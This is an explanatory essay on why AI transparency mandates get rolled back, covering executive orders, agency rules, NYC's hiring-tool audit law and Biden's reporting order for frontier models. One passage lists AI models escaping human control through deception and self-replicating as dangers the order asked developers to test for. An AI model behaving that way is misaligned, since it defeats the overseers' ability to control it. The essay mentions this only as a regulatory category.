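# Why AI transparency mandates get rolled back and which ones survive

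## What an AI transparency mandate is and how each legal form can be undone

An AI transparency mandate is a legal duty to disclose information about an AI system to the public, a customer, an affected person or a regulator. Since 2023 the US federal government, several US states and the European Union have placed such duties on companies that develop AI systems and on organisations that use them. For example, a developer may have to publish a summary of its training data, or an employer may have to tell job applicants that software will score their applications. Governments have since withdrawn, cut back or postponed many of these duties. Others remain in force, and some have been adopted in other jurisdictions.

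A rollback is any official act that ends or weakens a mandate. How hard this is depends on the mandate's legal form, meaning the kind of legal instrument that creates the duty. A US president can end a duty created by an executive order by signing a new one. An EU regulation changes only when the European Parliament and the Council agree on a text that the European Commission has proposed.

### Four questions that define a mandate

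Any mandate can be described by who discloses, what they disclose, to whom, and with what penalty. These four questions are adapted from Fung, Graham and Weil's *Full Disclosure* (2007). *Full Disclosure* studied eighteen disclosure policies, most of them American, and found five common features: a policy purpose, a set of disclosers, a defined scope of information, a set format and channel, and a means of enforcement. The list omits the audience because the older laws mostly left it vague, defining the users as "the public". AI laws tend to be more specific about the audience, and the choice of audience greatly affects what a company has to produce.

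Transparency mandates often require more than one party to disclose information. The EU AI Act (2024) divides its duties for high-risk systems between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A system is high-risk if it is used in a listed sensitive area, such as hiring, or as a safety part of a regulated product. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) traces the division to differences in access, expertise and control. A provider knows how it trained the system, while a deployer knows which decisions it uses the system for.

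Each of the four audiences has its own kind of disclosure:

- The public: California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their training datasets, as Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, describe.
- The customer: under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly.
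- The affected person: under Article 50 of the same act, people who interact with an AI system must learn that they are doing so.
- The regulator: Article 73 obliges providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities.

The customer and the affected person can be different people even in a simple exchange. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that sends an email for its user. The recipient may not know about the AI, although the user does.

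*AI Watermarking* (2026), a survey of legislative documents on labelling AI-generated content, counted 22 that mention no penalty, 13 with monetary penalties and 8 that treat a breach as a violation of an existing statute. Another law may still penalize a breach when the text itself does not, but companies have less reason to worry about a bill that mentions no penalty.

### Disclosure duties and substantive duties

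Legislatures often enact disclosure duties together with substantive duties. A substantive duty requires a company to do something about its system or its conduct, such as taking reasonable care against discrimination, having an auditor test the system, or carrying out an impact assessment (a documented review of the system's likely harms). A disclosure duty requires the company only to hand over information. It sets no performance target and prescribes no technology, and it relies on whoever receives the information to act on it. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) therefore thought disclosure was the wrong tool for hazards that nobody should tolerate, such as mercury in food, which they thought called for a ban.

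Suppose a company called Northfield sells Sift, a program that scores job applications from 0 to 100, and a hospital uses Sift to decide whom to interview.

| Duty | Kind | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Disclosure | Northfield posts a summary of the past applications on which it trained Sift. |
| Information for customers | Disclosure | Northfield tells the hospital what a score of 60 means, how often Sift errs and for which jobs nobody has tested it. |
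| Notice to applicants | Disclosure | The hospital tells applicants that software will score them. |
| Incident report | Disclosure | Northfield notifies a state agency on finding that Sift marks down applicants over fifty. |
| Duty of care | Substantive | Northfield and the hospital take reasonable steps to prevent discrimination, and are liable if they do not. |
| Audit | Substantive | An outside auditor compares Sift's scores for men and women and for different ethnic groups. |
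| Impact assessment | Substantive | Before first use, the hospital writes down Sift's purpose, the people it affects, the likely harms and the plan for human oversight. |

Northfield and the hospital could comply with all four disclosure duties without changing Sift, though ordinary discrimination law would still apply. The substantive duties cost more to comply with and can be violated in more ways.

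Some laws attach a disclosure to a substantive duty. Requiring a hospital to carry out an impact assessment is a substantive duty, and requiring it to send the assessment to a regulator adds a disclosure duty. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, also combines the two by requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to have a bias audit and publish a summary of the results. Article 27 of the EU AI Act is closer to a substantive duty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it as requiring public bodies and some private deployers to assess a system's risks to fundamental rights before first use, covering the persons affected, the oversight measures and the arrangements if the risks materialise. The distinction matters for rollback because a legislature can remove the duty of care and the audit but keep the notice to applicants.

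### Executive orders

An executive order is a directive from the US president that has the force of law while it is in effect. A president undoes one by issuing a new order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024), a president can generally amend, repeal or replace any earlier order, including a predecessor's. The new order requires no comment period or vote and can take effect before it is published.

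One standard example of presidents reversing each other's orders involves a disclosure duty. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that the law did not require them to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993. George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009. Each reversal came within weeks of the new president's inauguration.

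When a president's instructions are revoked, the rules that agencies adopted under them stay in force until the agencies rescind them. But the revocation gives agencies an argument for doing so. When the White House's Council on Environmental Quality removed its environmental review regulations in 2025 without first taking public comment, it cited the withdrawal of the underlying order among its reasons, as Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) note in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*.

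### Agency rules

Federal agencies make binding rules under powers that Congress delegates to them, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs both making and rescinding those rules. According to *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021), an agency rescinds a rule by publishing a proposal, taking public comments, answering the significant ones and issuing a final rule, which generally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. The agency must also give reasons that will hold up in court. It has to show that the new policy fits the underlying statute, and address any factual findings that supported the old rule and the interests of people who relied on it. Courts have typically required the same procedure for postponing a compliance deadline, because a postponement in effect amends the rule.

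The statute lets an agency skip notice and comment if it finds "good cause", meaning that the procedure would be ["impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest"](#). Courts have read the exception narrowly, as something close to an emergency power.

 The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) covers the doctrine in detail.

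According to Hart-Curran and Kranz, the second Trump administration has used the good-cause exception far more freely, including to delay rules. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency extended deadlines in its methane standards for oil and gas sites through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. Environmental groups sued. In December the agency issued a final version, and the court declared the first challenge moot without deciding whether good cause had existed. The deadlines had moved in the meantime. Notice-and-comment procedure therefore protects a rule fairly well against rescission but less well against a short delay.

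Congress can undo a new rule faster under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Agencies must submit new rules to Congress, which then has 60 legislative days to start disapproving them by joint resolution. The resolution needs a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature, and senators cannot filibuster it. If Congress adjourns before the period ends, the period restarts in the next session, so a new president's allies in Congress can vote to overturn the previous administration's last rules. *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026) counts one use of the Act before 2017, 16 in 2017, three in 2021 and 22 in 2025.

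Disapproval also bars the agency from issuing a rule in "substantially the same" form unless Congress authorises it. The scope of this bar is unsettled, and the leading case concerns disclosure. In 2017 Congress disapproved a broad Federal Communications Commission privacy order that included rules on notifying customers of data breaches. In 2024 the commission issued an order on breach notification alone. A federal appeals court upheld it in August 2025, reasoning that the statute requires comparing whole rules. The dissenting judge objected that agencies could now evade a disapproval with minor changes. The commission then obtained a pause in the case to reconsider its order, so the precedent may not last.

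The 60-day limit also doesn't always protect older actions. If an agency never submitted an action, a member of Congress can ask the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, whether it counts as a rule. The Regulatory Review's *Getting the Most Out of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that if the office concludes it does, the 60-day period starts on the date of that opinion, however old the action is. Congress could therefore disapprove a disclosure duty years after an agency placed it in an unsubmitted guidance document.

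### State statutes

A state legislature can repeal or amend its own statute by passing another, normally with the governor's signature. It needs a majority, but it does not have to give the kind of reasons that a court requires from an agency.

A state statute can also lose its force against the legislature's wishes. A court can bar officials from enforcing it, for example on the ground that it compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. The statute then stays on the books but has no effect unless a higher court reverses the ruling. Federal law can also displace state law, which is called preemption. Congress can do this by statute, and an agency can do it by rule where Congress has given it the power. A president has no general power to set aside a state statute by executive order.

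California's vehicle emission standards show how a state can lose a policy it never repealed. Under the Clean Air Act, California needs a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency to set stricter standards than the federal ones. In 2025 Congress used the Congressional Review Act to disapprove three waivers, although the Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had concluded that waivers were not rules under the Act. California and other states sued, and the court had not ruled by February 2026, when Hart-Curran wrote.

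### EU regulations

Under the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an EU regulation is binding in its entirety and applies directly in all member states. A national parliament therefore cannot repeal one, though a national authority can be slow to enforce it.

Changing a regulation such as the AI Act takes the same procedure as adopting it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes an amending law. The European Parliament can generally only ask the Commission for a proposal, according to a European Parliament fact sheet (2026). Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must agree on the same text in up to three readings, the first of which has no time limit. More than 85% of laws pass by the end of the first reading or the beginning of the second, according to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*. The EU's Court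 of Justice can also annul a regulation that breaches the treaties.

Deadlines are part of the text, so postponing one also takes the full procedure. If the institutions don't finish before the deadline, the duty starts on the original date. Anyone who wants a delay is therefore under pressure to settle quickly, and anyone who wants something in return for agreeing has some leverage.

### Kinds of rollback

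The hospital's duty to notify applicants about Sift could end or weaken in six ways. If the duty rested on an executive order, the president could revoke it. If it rested on a statute, the legislature could repeal it, just as an agency could rescind its own rule. Narrowing would reduce the duty, perhaps by exempting hospitals with fewer than 500 employees or by dropping the applicant's right to an explanation. A delay would move the starting date, and if it came before that date, no hospital would yet have had to send a notice. Through preemption, Congress or a federal agency could override a duty imposed by a state. Under non-enforcement, the text stays in place, but officials decline to act on it, or cannot because a court has forbidden them or the legislature has denied them funds.

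These can follow one another. A legislature that delays a duty has bought time in which to narrow or repeal it.

### Durability, compliance and usefulness

A mandate is durable if it stays in legal force with its main duties intact, whether or not companies obey it or the disclosures help anyone. Shen and colleagues, who studied laws on training data, describe an "enforcement gap" between what a law requires and what anyone checks. Outsiders can rarely verify a training-data summary by examining the finished model, so a false summary may go unnoticed for as long as the law lasts. Incident reporting has a similar weakness. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) distinguishes the nominal duty to report from effective reporting, which depends on factors such as timeliness, the regulator's capacity and the sanctions for failing to report.

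Even an honest disclosure may be of little use. AB 2013 makes developers state whether their datasets include personal information, but a person can't tell from that statement whether her own blog is included. She would need some way to query the dataset. An older example is the contaminant reports that US water authorities have had to send customers since 1996. *Governance by Transparency*, the opening chapter of *Full Disclosure*, describes reports full of technical terms and as much as a year out of date. In Washington, D.C., customers received reports assuring them that the water was safe while officials knew of lead contamination.

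A law can thus be durable and nearly worthless, and it may even last because it is worthless, since a company has little reason to lobby against a duty that costs it nothing. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002), however, puts more weight on how costs and benefits fall on disclosers and users. A legislature can also repeal a mandate that was working, and companies can keep publishing voluntarily what the law no longer requires, so counting published documents is a poor way to tell whether a mandate has survived.

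## What older disclosure laws show about survival

A mandate's legal form determines how hard it is to undo, but doesn't explain why governments attack some mandates and leave others alone. Fung and colleagues offer the fullest theory of why this happens, based on a 2002 comparison of six American disclosure systems that they extended to fifteen in *Full Disclosure*. Their theory starts with who bears the burden of disclosure and who benefits.

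### Concentrated costs and scattered benefits

A disclosure law burdens a fairly small number of organisations, which have to collect the information and may embarrass themselves or help their competitors by publishing it. Many more people benefit, but each gains only a little. Companies usually have a trade association that can lobby for them, while the users of the information usually don't.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought it surprising, given these incentives, that legislatures ever pass such laws. Yet *Full Disclosure* counts 133 federal disclosure policies adopted between 1996 and 2005, according to a review in The American Prospect. Fung and colleagues attribute such laws to scandals or disasters, which briefly focus public attention and weaken the companies' political position. Once attention fades, organised companies again face unorganised users, and the law tends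 to decay unless the users organise or some of the disclosing companies come to benefit from it.

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, which made banks report where they lent, gained supporters after it passed. The banking industry had opposed it, and the Senate passed it by only 47 votes to 45. At first, anyone who wanted the figures had to ask for them at a bank's offices. In 1977 Congress required banks to meet the credit needs of the communities where they operated, and regulators began to consider lending records when deciding on mergers. This gave community groups a reason to study the figures, since they could oppose a merger if the bank was neglecting their neighbourhood. In 1989 they persuaded Congress to make banks also report rejected applications and the race, sex and income of applicants. Meanwhile, some banks became good at lending in poorer areas and occasionally supported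 the disclosure law in public.

In 1959, after hearings on corruption, Congress required labor unions to report their finances so that members could hold their officers to account. Until 2000, a member who wanted to see a report had to visit a Labor Department reading room or order a copy by mail and pay by the page. Few unions had a group independent of the officers that could read the reports for members. In 1997 the department answered about 8,000 requests for reports, when the law covered 13 million members.

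*Full Disclosure* combines the two conditions into four cases:

| Are users organised? | Do some disclosers benefit? | What the theory predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fairly steady improvement | Mortgage lending, nutrition labels |
| Yes | No | Advances and retreats, depending on who is in power | Campaign contributions |
| No | Yes | Little development | Hospital errors (proposed in 1999, then blocked) |
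| No | No | Little use, weak implementation, gradual erosion | Union finances |

The scheme classifies policies whose outcomes were already known, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests it. In this theory, a policy is sustainable if its scope, accuracy and use improve over time, which is a stricter standard than staying in force. The union law has stayed in force for more than sixty years, though hardly anyone read its disclosures for most of that time. The theory is therefore better at predicting which laws will stagnate than which ones a legislature will repeal.

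The union law also gained support from business groups, which favored the Bush administration's 2003 requirement for much more detailed reports. Some long-standing campaigners for union democracy opposed the change. A mandate can evidently win support from opponents of the groups that must disclose, as well as from its intended users.

### Why some reforms become hard to reverse

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik asks why some major reforms last after Congress enacts them while others unravel. He studies reforms made on behalf of the general public, often against powerful interests, as Kelman (2008) notes in a review. These reforms start with the same imbalance as disclosure laws. Patashnik argues that a reform lasts if it breaks up the set of institutions and interest groups that sustained the old policy and changes what the remaining groups want.

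Congress freed airline fares and routes in 1978, and by the mid-1980s it had closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had controlled them. By then, new airlines had entered, the old ones had rebuilt their networks, and the industry had invested heavily in the deregulated system. The 1996 farm law was less thorough. It replaced subsidies tied to crop prices with fixed payments, but left the farm lobby and the agriculture committees in place. When prices fell, Congress voted emergency aid, and in 2002 it brought back price-linked subsidies.

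Applied to disclosure, Patashnik's argument suggests that mandates become harder to repeal the longer they are in force. After some years, companies have built reporting systems, other firms may be selling analyses of the data, and regulators may depend on it for other decisions. All of them would lose something if the mandate were repealed. Before the first deadline, most of the costs are still to come and nobody has used the information, so opponents have more to gain from repeal and supporters have less to defend.

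### Toxic releases, oil payments and hospital prices

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Each year, manufacturers had to report how many pounds of each listed chemical each factory released. The Environmental Protection Agency saw the reporting as a paperwork burden, and manufacturers won several concessions, including permission to estimate their releases. Then journalists and community groups began ranking factories by their totals, and large companies such as Monsanto and 3M promised big cuts. Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, according to the agency. Some of that drop may come from changes in how companies estimated releases, and outsiders rarely checked the estimates.

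The inventory had organised users but cost manufacturers a lot, so the theory predicts both expansions and cutbacks. The Clinton administration extended it to more chemicals and to industries such as mining and power generation. In December 2006, under George W. Bush, the agency allowed many more factories to file a short form, which names a chemical without giving the quantities. For most chemicals, the limit for using the short form rose from 500 to 5,000 pounds of waste a year, as long as no more than 2,000 pounds went into the environment. Twelve states sued. In March 2009 Congress used a spending law to cancel the change and restore the old limits.

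The loosening lasted a little over two years. Environmental groups had been using the inventory since the late 1980s, and several state governments were willing to defend it in court, which fits both theories. But the reversal came only after Democrats had won the presidency as well as both houses of Congress. Organised users kept raising the issue until their allies were in power. If the 2008 election had gone differently, the short form might have stayed.

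Two versions of a rule on payments by oil, gas and mining companies were overturned. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to make these companies disclose what they pay governments for the right to extract resources. The aim was to help citizens of resource-rich countries find out where the money went. The SEC issued a rule in 2012, and a federal court struck it down in 2013 after the oil industry sued. The SEC issued another in 2016, but Congress disapproved it in February 2017 under the Congressional Review Act, so any replacement had to be substantially different.

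However, Congress had left the Dodd-Frank provision in place, so the commission was still legally required to write a rule. It adopted a third version in December 2020. The 2016 version had generally required companies to report payments for each project, and defined a project by its contract. The 2020 version lets a company combine contracts for the same resource, extracted in the same way, across a province or state. It also exempts many smaller companies. A resident of an oil-producing province can therefore learn what a company paid across the province, but often not what it paid for the field next to her town.

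Companies' first reports under the new rule were due in 2024, fourteen years after the statute. The users were organised. Oxfam America, for example, sued the commission for taking too long. They couldn't prevent the disapproval, but afterwards they still had a statute to enforce. If the rule had rested on the commission's general powers, the commission could have dropped the matter. Fung and colleagues' theory explains little of this difference, because it concerns interests more than legal form.

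The third case is the prices that US health insurers negotiate with hospitals and doctors. Insurers long treated these as secret. A federal rule finalised in October 2020, in the last months of the first Trump administration, required insurers to publish them from July 2022, when Joe Biden was president. Many of the files were enormous and included prices for services that the listed doctor would never perform. In October 2026 the second Trump administration finalised an overhaul. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Trump administration revamps insurer price transparency reporting*, says the overhaul is meant to remove this clutter, and reports that employers welcomed the changes while insurers got a mixed result.

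Employers buy most private health insurance in the United States and can save money by comparing prices, so they are unusually motivated users. They also have their own associations and consultants. Donald Trump's support for a rule from his own first term is weak evidence for the theory, since presidents tend to keep their own policies. The Biden administration's implementation of the rule is stronger evidence, because it meant the mandate had support from both parties. The overhaul also shows why not every cut in required data should count as a rollback, since removing useless entries may leave users better off without weakening the mandate.

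### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City passed Local Law 144 in late 2021 and, after two delays, put it into effect in July 2023. An independent auditor must test each automated hiring or promotion tool every year for bias by sex and race. Employers must publish the audits and tell candidates that they use the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

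The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which divides each group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. Suppose the hospital that uses Sift, the program that scores job applications, is in New York. If Sift selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 35% divided by 50%, or 0.7. Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the hospital could keep using Sift, but it would have published a figure that a rejected applicant's lawyer could use in a discrimination suit.

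This gives the hospital a reason to avoid the law, and the city's definition makes that possible. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. The hospital needs no audit if it gives Sift's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight and doesn't let the score override the recruiter. Giving the score slightly more weight would trigger the audit requirement. Applicants can't see the weights, and the law provides no procedure for challenging an employer's conclusion that it is exempt.

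*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier analysis of the public comments on the city's rules, which found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of the tools. As with toxic releases and nutrition labels, companies that could not stop a disclosure law limited its scope while officials were writing it.

#### How many employers published anything

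Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested what job seekers could find. In October and November 2023, they had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers, randomly sampled from a list made up mostly of organisations that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking at its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages.

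Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The other employers may not have broken the law. An employer without an audit might not use such tools, might use them in a way that falls outside the definition, or might be ignoring its obligations. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the outside, so they can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance." The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. When the researchers contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

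Some employers may have stopped using the tools instead of publishing audit results. One told the researchers it had done so for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fair the human reviewers were, which employers don't have to audit.

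The published audits were probably not typical either. Nearly all their impact ratios were above 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that level. The auditors also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8, but they couldn't establish why.

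Disclosures remained rare as time passed. By early November 2024, after more than a year of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports, covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers overwrote their old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. A newspaper or advocacy group that wanted to rank employers, as others had ranked factories, would first have had to spend months finding the data.

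#### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the law's first two years, which found the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors placed test calls to the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

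All 32 companies had published audits, and the department found them on lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department was therefore reviewing the quality of disclosures by employers that accepted the law applied to them. It could not tell from this review how many others should have published audits but hadn't. An employer that posted an imperfect audit was more likely to attract the department's attention than one that posted nothing.

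The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and pointed to its limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better training and closer review of audits. But it declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to investigate why it received so few complaints. A likely reason is that applicants who receive no notice cannot know that software scored them.

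#### Why an ineffective law can last

Local Law 144 lacks both supports that Fung and colleagues identify. Job seekers are scattered, and most stop caring about an employer's software once they find a job. Employers gain little from publishing an audit unless the results are good. The law has therefore produced little information and been weakly enforced, but the city has not repealed it.

Employer discretion helps explain this. A company that dislikes the law can change how it uses a tool, or how it describes that use, and conclude that it is exempt. This is much easier than campaigning for repeal, which would also mean arguing in public against checking for race and sex bias. The employers with the strongest objections therefore have the least need to fight the law. Manufacturers had no comparable way to avoid the Toxics Release Inventory, which applied to factories in listed industries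 that made or used more than a set quantity of a listed chemical. Those that wanted relief had to get the thresholds changed, which led to an open political fight.

Closing the gap could therefore make the law more useful but also more likely to be rolled back. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, bills in the New York State legislature would cover tools that play a smaller part in decisions and would let applicants sue both employers and vendors. Companies would have far more reason to oppose such a law than the existing one.

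A dormant law can matter later because a new administration can enforce it without new legislation. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city's department now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decision-making one of his early priorities. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. If Levine starts to question employers' claims that they are exempt, the law will cost them more, and its survival will be a better test of its political support.

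### Predictions for AI mandates

These theories and cases suggest six predictions about AI mandates. The predictions overlap because a mandate that has been in force for years is also more likely to have organised users, so no single case can show which prediction matters most.

1. Mandates last longer when an organised group regularly uses the information. Employers with insurance prices are an example. A mandate addressed to the general public should be more vulnerable, unless journalists or advocacy groups take up the data.
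2. Mandates last longer when some of the companies that must disclose would rather keep them. Food manufacturers came to support federal nutrition labels partly because they preferred one national rule to conflicting state ones.
3. Mandates are most vulnerable before they take effect, when companies have not yet paid most of the costs and nobody has come to rely on the information.
4. A rule that a statute requires is more likely to return after a rollback, perhaps in a weaker form, than a rule that an agency or president chose to make.
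5. Mandates that expose companies to lawsuits or large costs attract more determined opposition than cheap ones. If so, legislatures should tend to drop expensive duties and keep simple notices.
6. Mandates that let companies decide whether they are covered tend to survive, but produce little information. A long-lived AI law with very few disclosures would fit this prediction, while one with precise coverage and many disclosures would owe its survival to something else.

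## Biden's AI order and the reporting that ended with it (2023–2026)

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies about their own work, but section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to make private companies report on the most powerful AI models they were building. Commerce collected one round of answers and began writing a rule to require quarterly reports. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, before Commerce had finished the rule.

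### What developers had to tell the government

The order covered "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and abilities that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of such abilities (Federal Register, 2023): helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block these uses.

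Companies that were developing such a model, or showed an intent to, had to report:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they guarded them against theft
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour and flaws, and what the company had done in response.

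The Commerce Department's standards agency was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run for four dangers: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and capacity.

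Companies gave this information only to the federal government. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which prohibits publishing what companies submit unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence, so journalists, researchers and customers could not see the reports.

The Defense Production Act lets a president demand reports from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Commerce argued in the Federal Register (2024) that manufacturers already used AI in aircraft, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, so the government needed to know who was building the strongest models, how reliable they were and whether an enemy could steal or disable them. The Mercatus Center, a think tank that favours light regulation, criticised using a Cold War defence law for this purpose, noting that worries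 about discrimination and lost jobs had also driven Biden's order.

The Act let Biden demand reports without a new law from Congress. But it leaves that decision to the president, so the next president was free to stop demanding them.

### How a training run compares with the threshold

The order used computing power to decide who had to report, because a developer can estimate it before training a model, when the model's abilities can't yet be measured. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as an addition or a multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

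Engineers usually estimate the total for a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training text. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters are included in the count.

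| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^25 | No |
| 1 trillion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

Sift, the program that scores job applications, would have been far below the threshold of 10^26 operations. With 100 million parameters and a billion tokens of training text, it would need about 6 × 10^17 operations to train, less than a hundred-millionth of the threshold.

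A developer can check the estimate against its hardware. Suppose it has 30,000 chips, each with a theoretical speed of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40% of that speed. Together they perform 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach the threshold of 10^26 operations after about 96 days. A run planned for 90 days would stay below the threshold, but an extra week would push it over.

The threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, it would take about a month. The government would have known which facilities could train a reportable model quickly, even if their owners had announced no plans to train one.

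The way operations were counted could decide whether a company had to report. If a multiplication followed by an addition counted as one operation, the third model in the table would need only 6 × 10^25 operations and fall below the reporting threshold. Commerce's proposed rule counted them as two.

The proposal was less clear about models trained in stages. Biden's order counted the computing used to train a model, whereas the proposed rule counted the computing used in a "training run". Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on a model's initial training and 3 × 10^25 on later fine-tuning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold, but neither stage does alone. The proposal's definition of training covered both stages but did not specify whether to add them together.

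Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to using computing thresholds at all. Computing power is an imperfect guide to danger, because a better training method can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. Under a threshold based on abilities, however, companies would not have known whether they had to report until they had built the model. Such a threshold would also have made it harder for the government to learn about training plans, which was one of the order's aims.

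### The proposed quarterly reports

The order gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. A single survey would soon be out of date because developers' plans change quickly, so in September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule that would require regular reports.

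Under the proposal, a company would email the bureau every quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months of the notification's due date. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one. A company that stopped these activities would have to confirm that every quarter for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

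The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that all or virtually all models in use fell below the 10^26 threshold. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The agency's own estimate left out concerns that may have mattered more to companies, such as the risk that a leak would expose their plans to competitors. Still, the paperwork would have been a small expense for companies that could afford to train these models.

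### How the reporting ended

Trump revoked Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148, which also cancelled dozens of Biden's other orders and actions. The AI order was item (ggg), the fifty-ninth on the list, according to a note in the U.S. Code. In the opening of Order 14148, Trump attacks diversity programmes, border policy and climate regulation but gives no separate reason for revoking the AI order.

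Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, describing existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation. He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days and revised rules on the government's own use of AI within 60 days. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the approach as reducing regulatory burdens and promoting innovation. Neither order identified a specific harm from the reports that developers had sent to Commerce.

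The Bureau of Industry and Security had still not finalized its proposed rule, so the rule was not binding. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, listed it as unfinished in November 2024. The revocation then removed the presidential instruction the bureau had been carrying out. Commerce kept its general power to survey industry under the Defense Production Act, but had no standing order to use it on AI developers.

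A final rule would have stayed in force until the bureau rescinded it, but that might have delayed the end of reporting by only a few months. The new administration controlled the bureau, and Congress could have used the Congressional Review Act to overturn a rule finished in late 2024.

Because a statute required an oil and mining payments rule, the rule returned after Congress disapproved it, but no statute required Commerce to collect reports on AI models.

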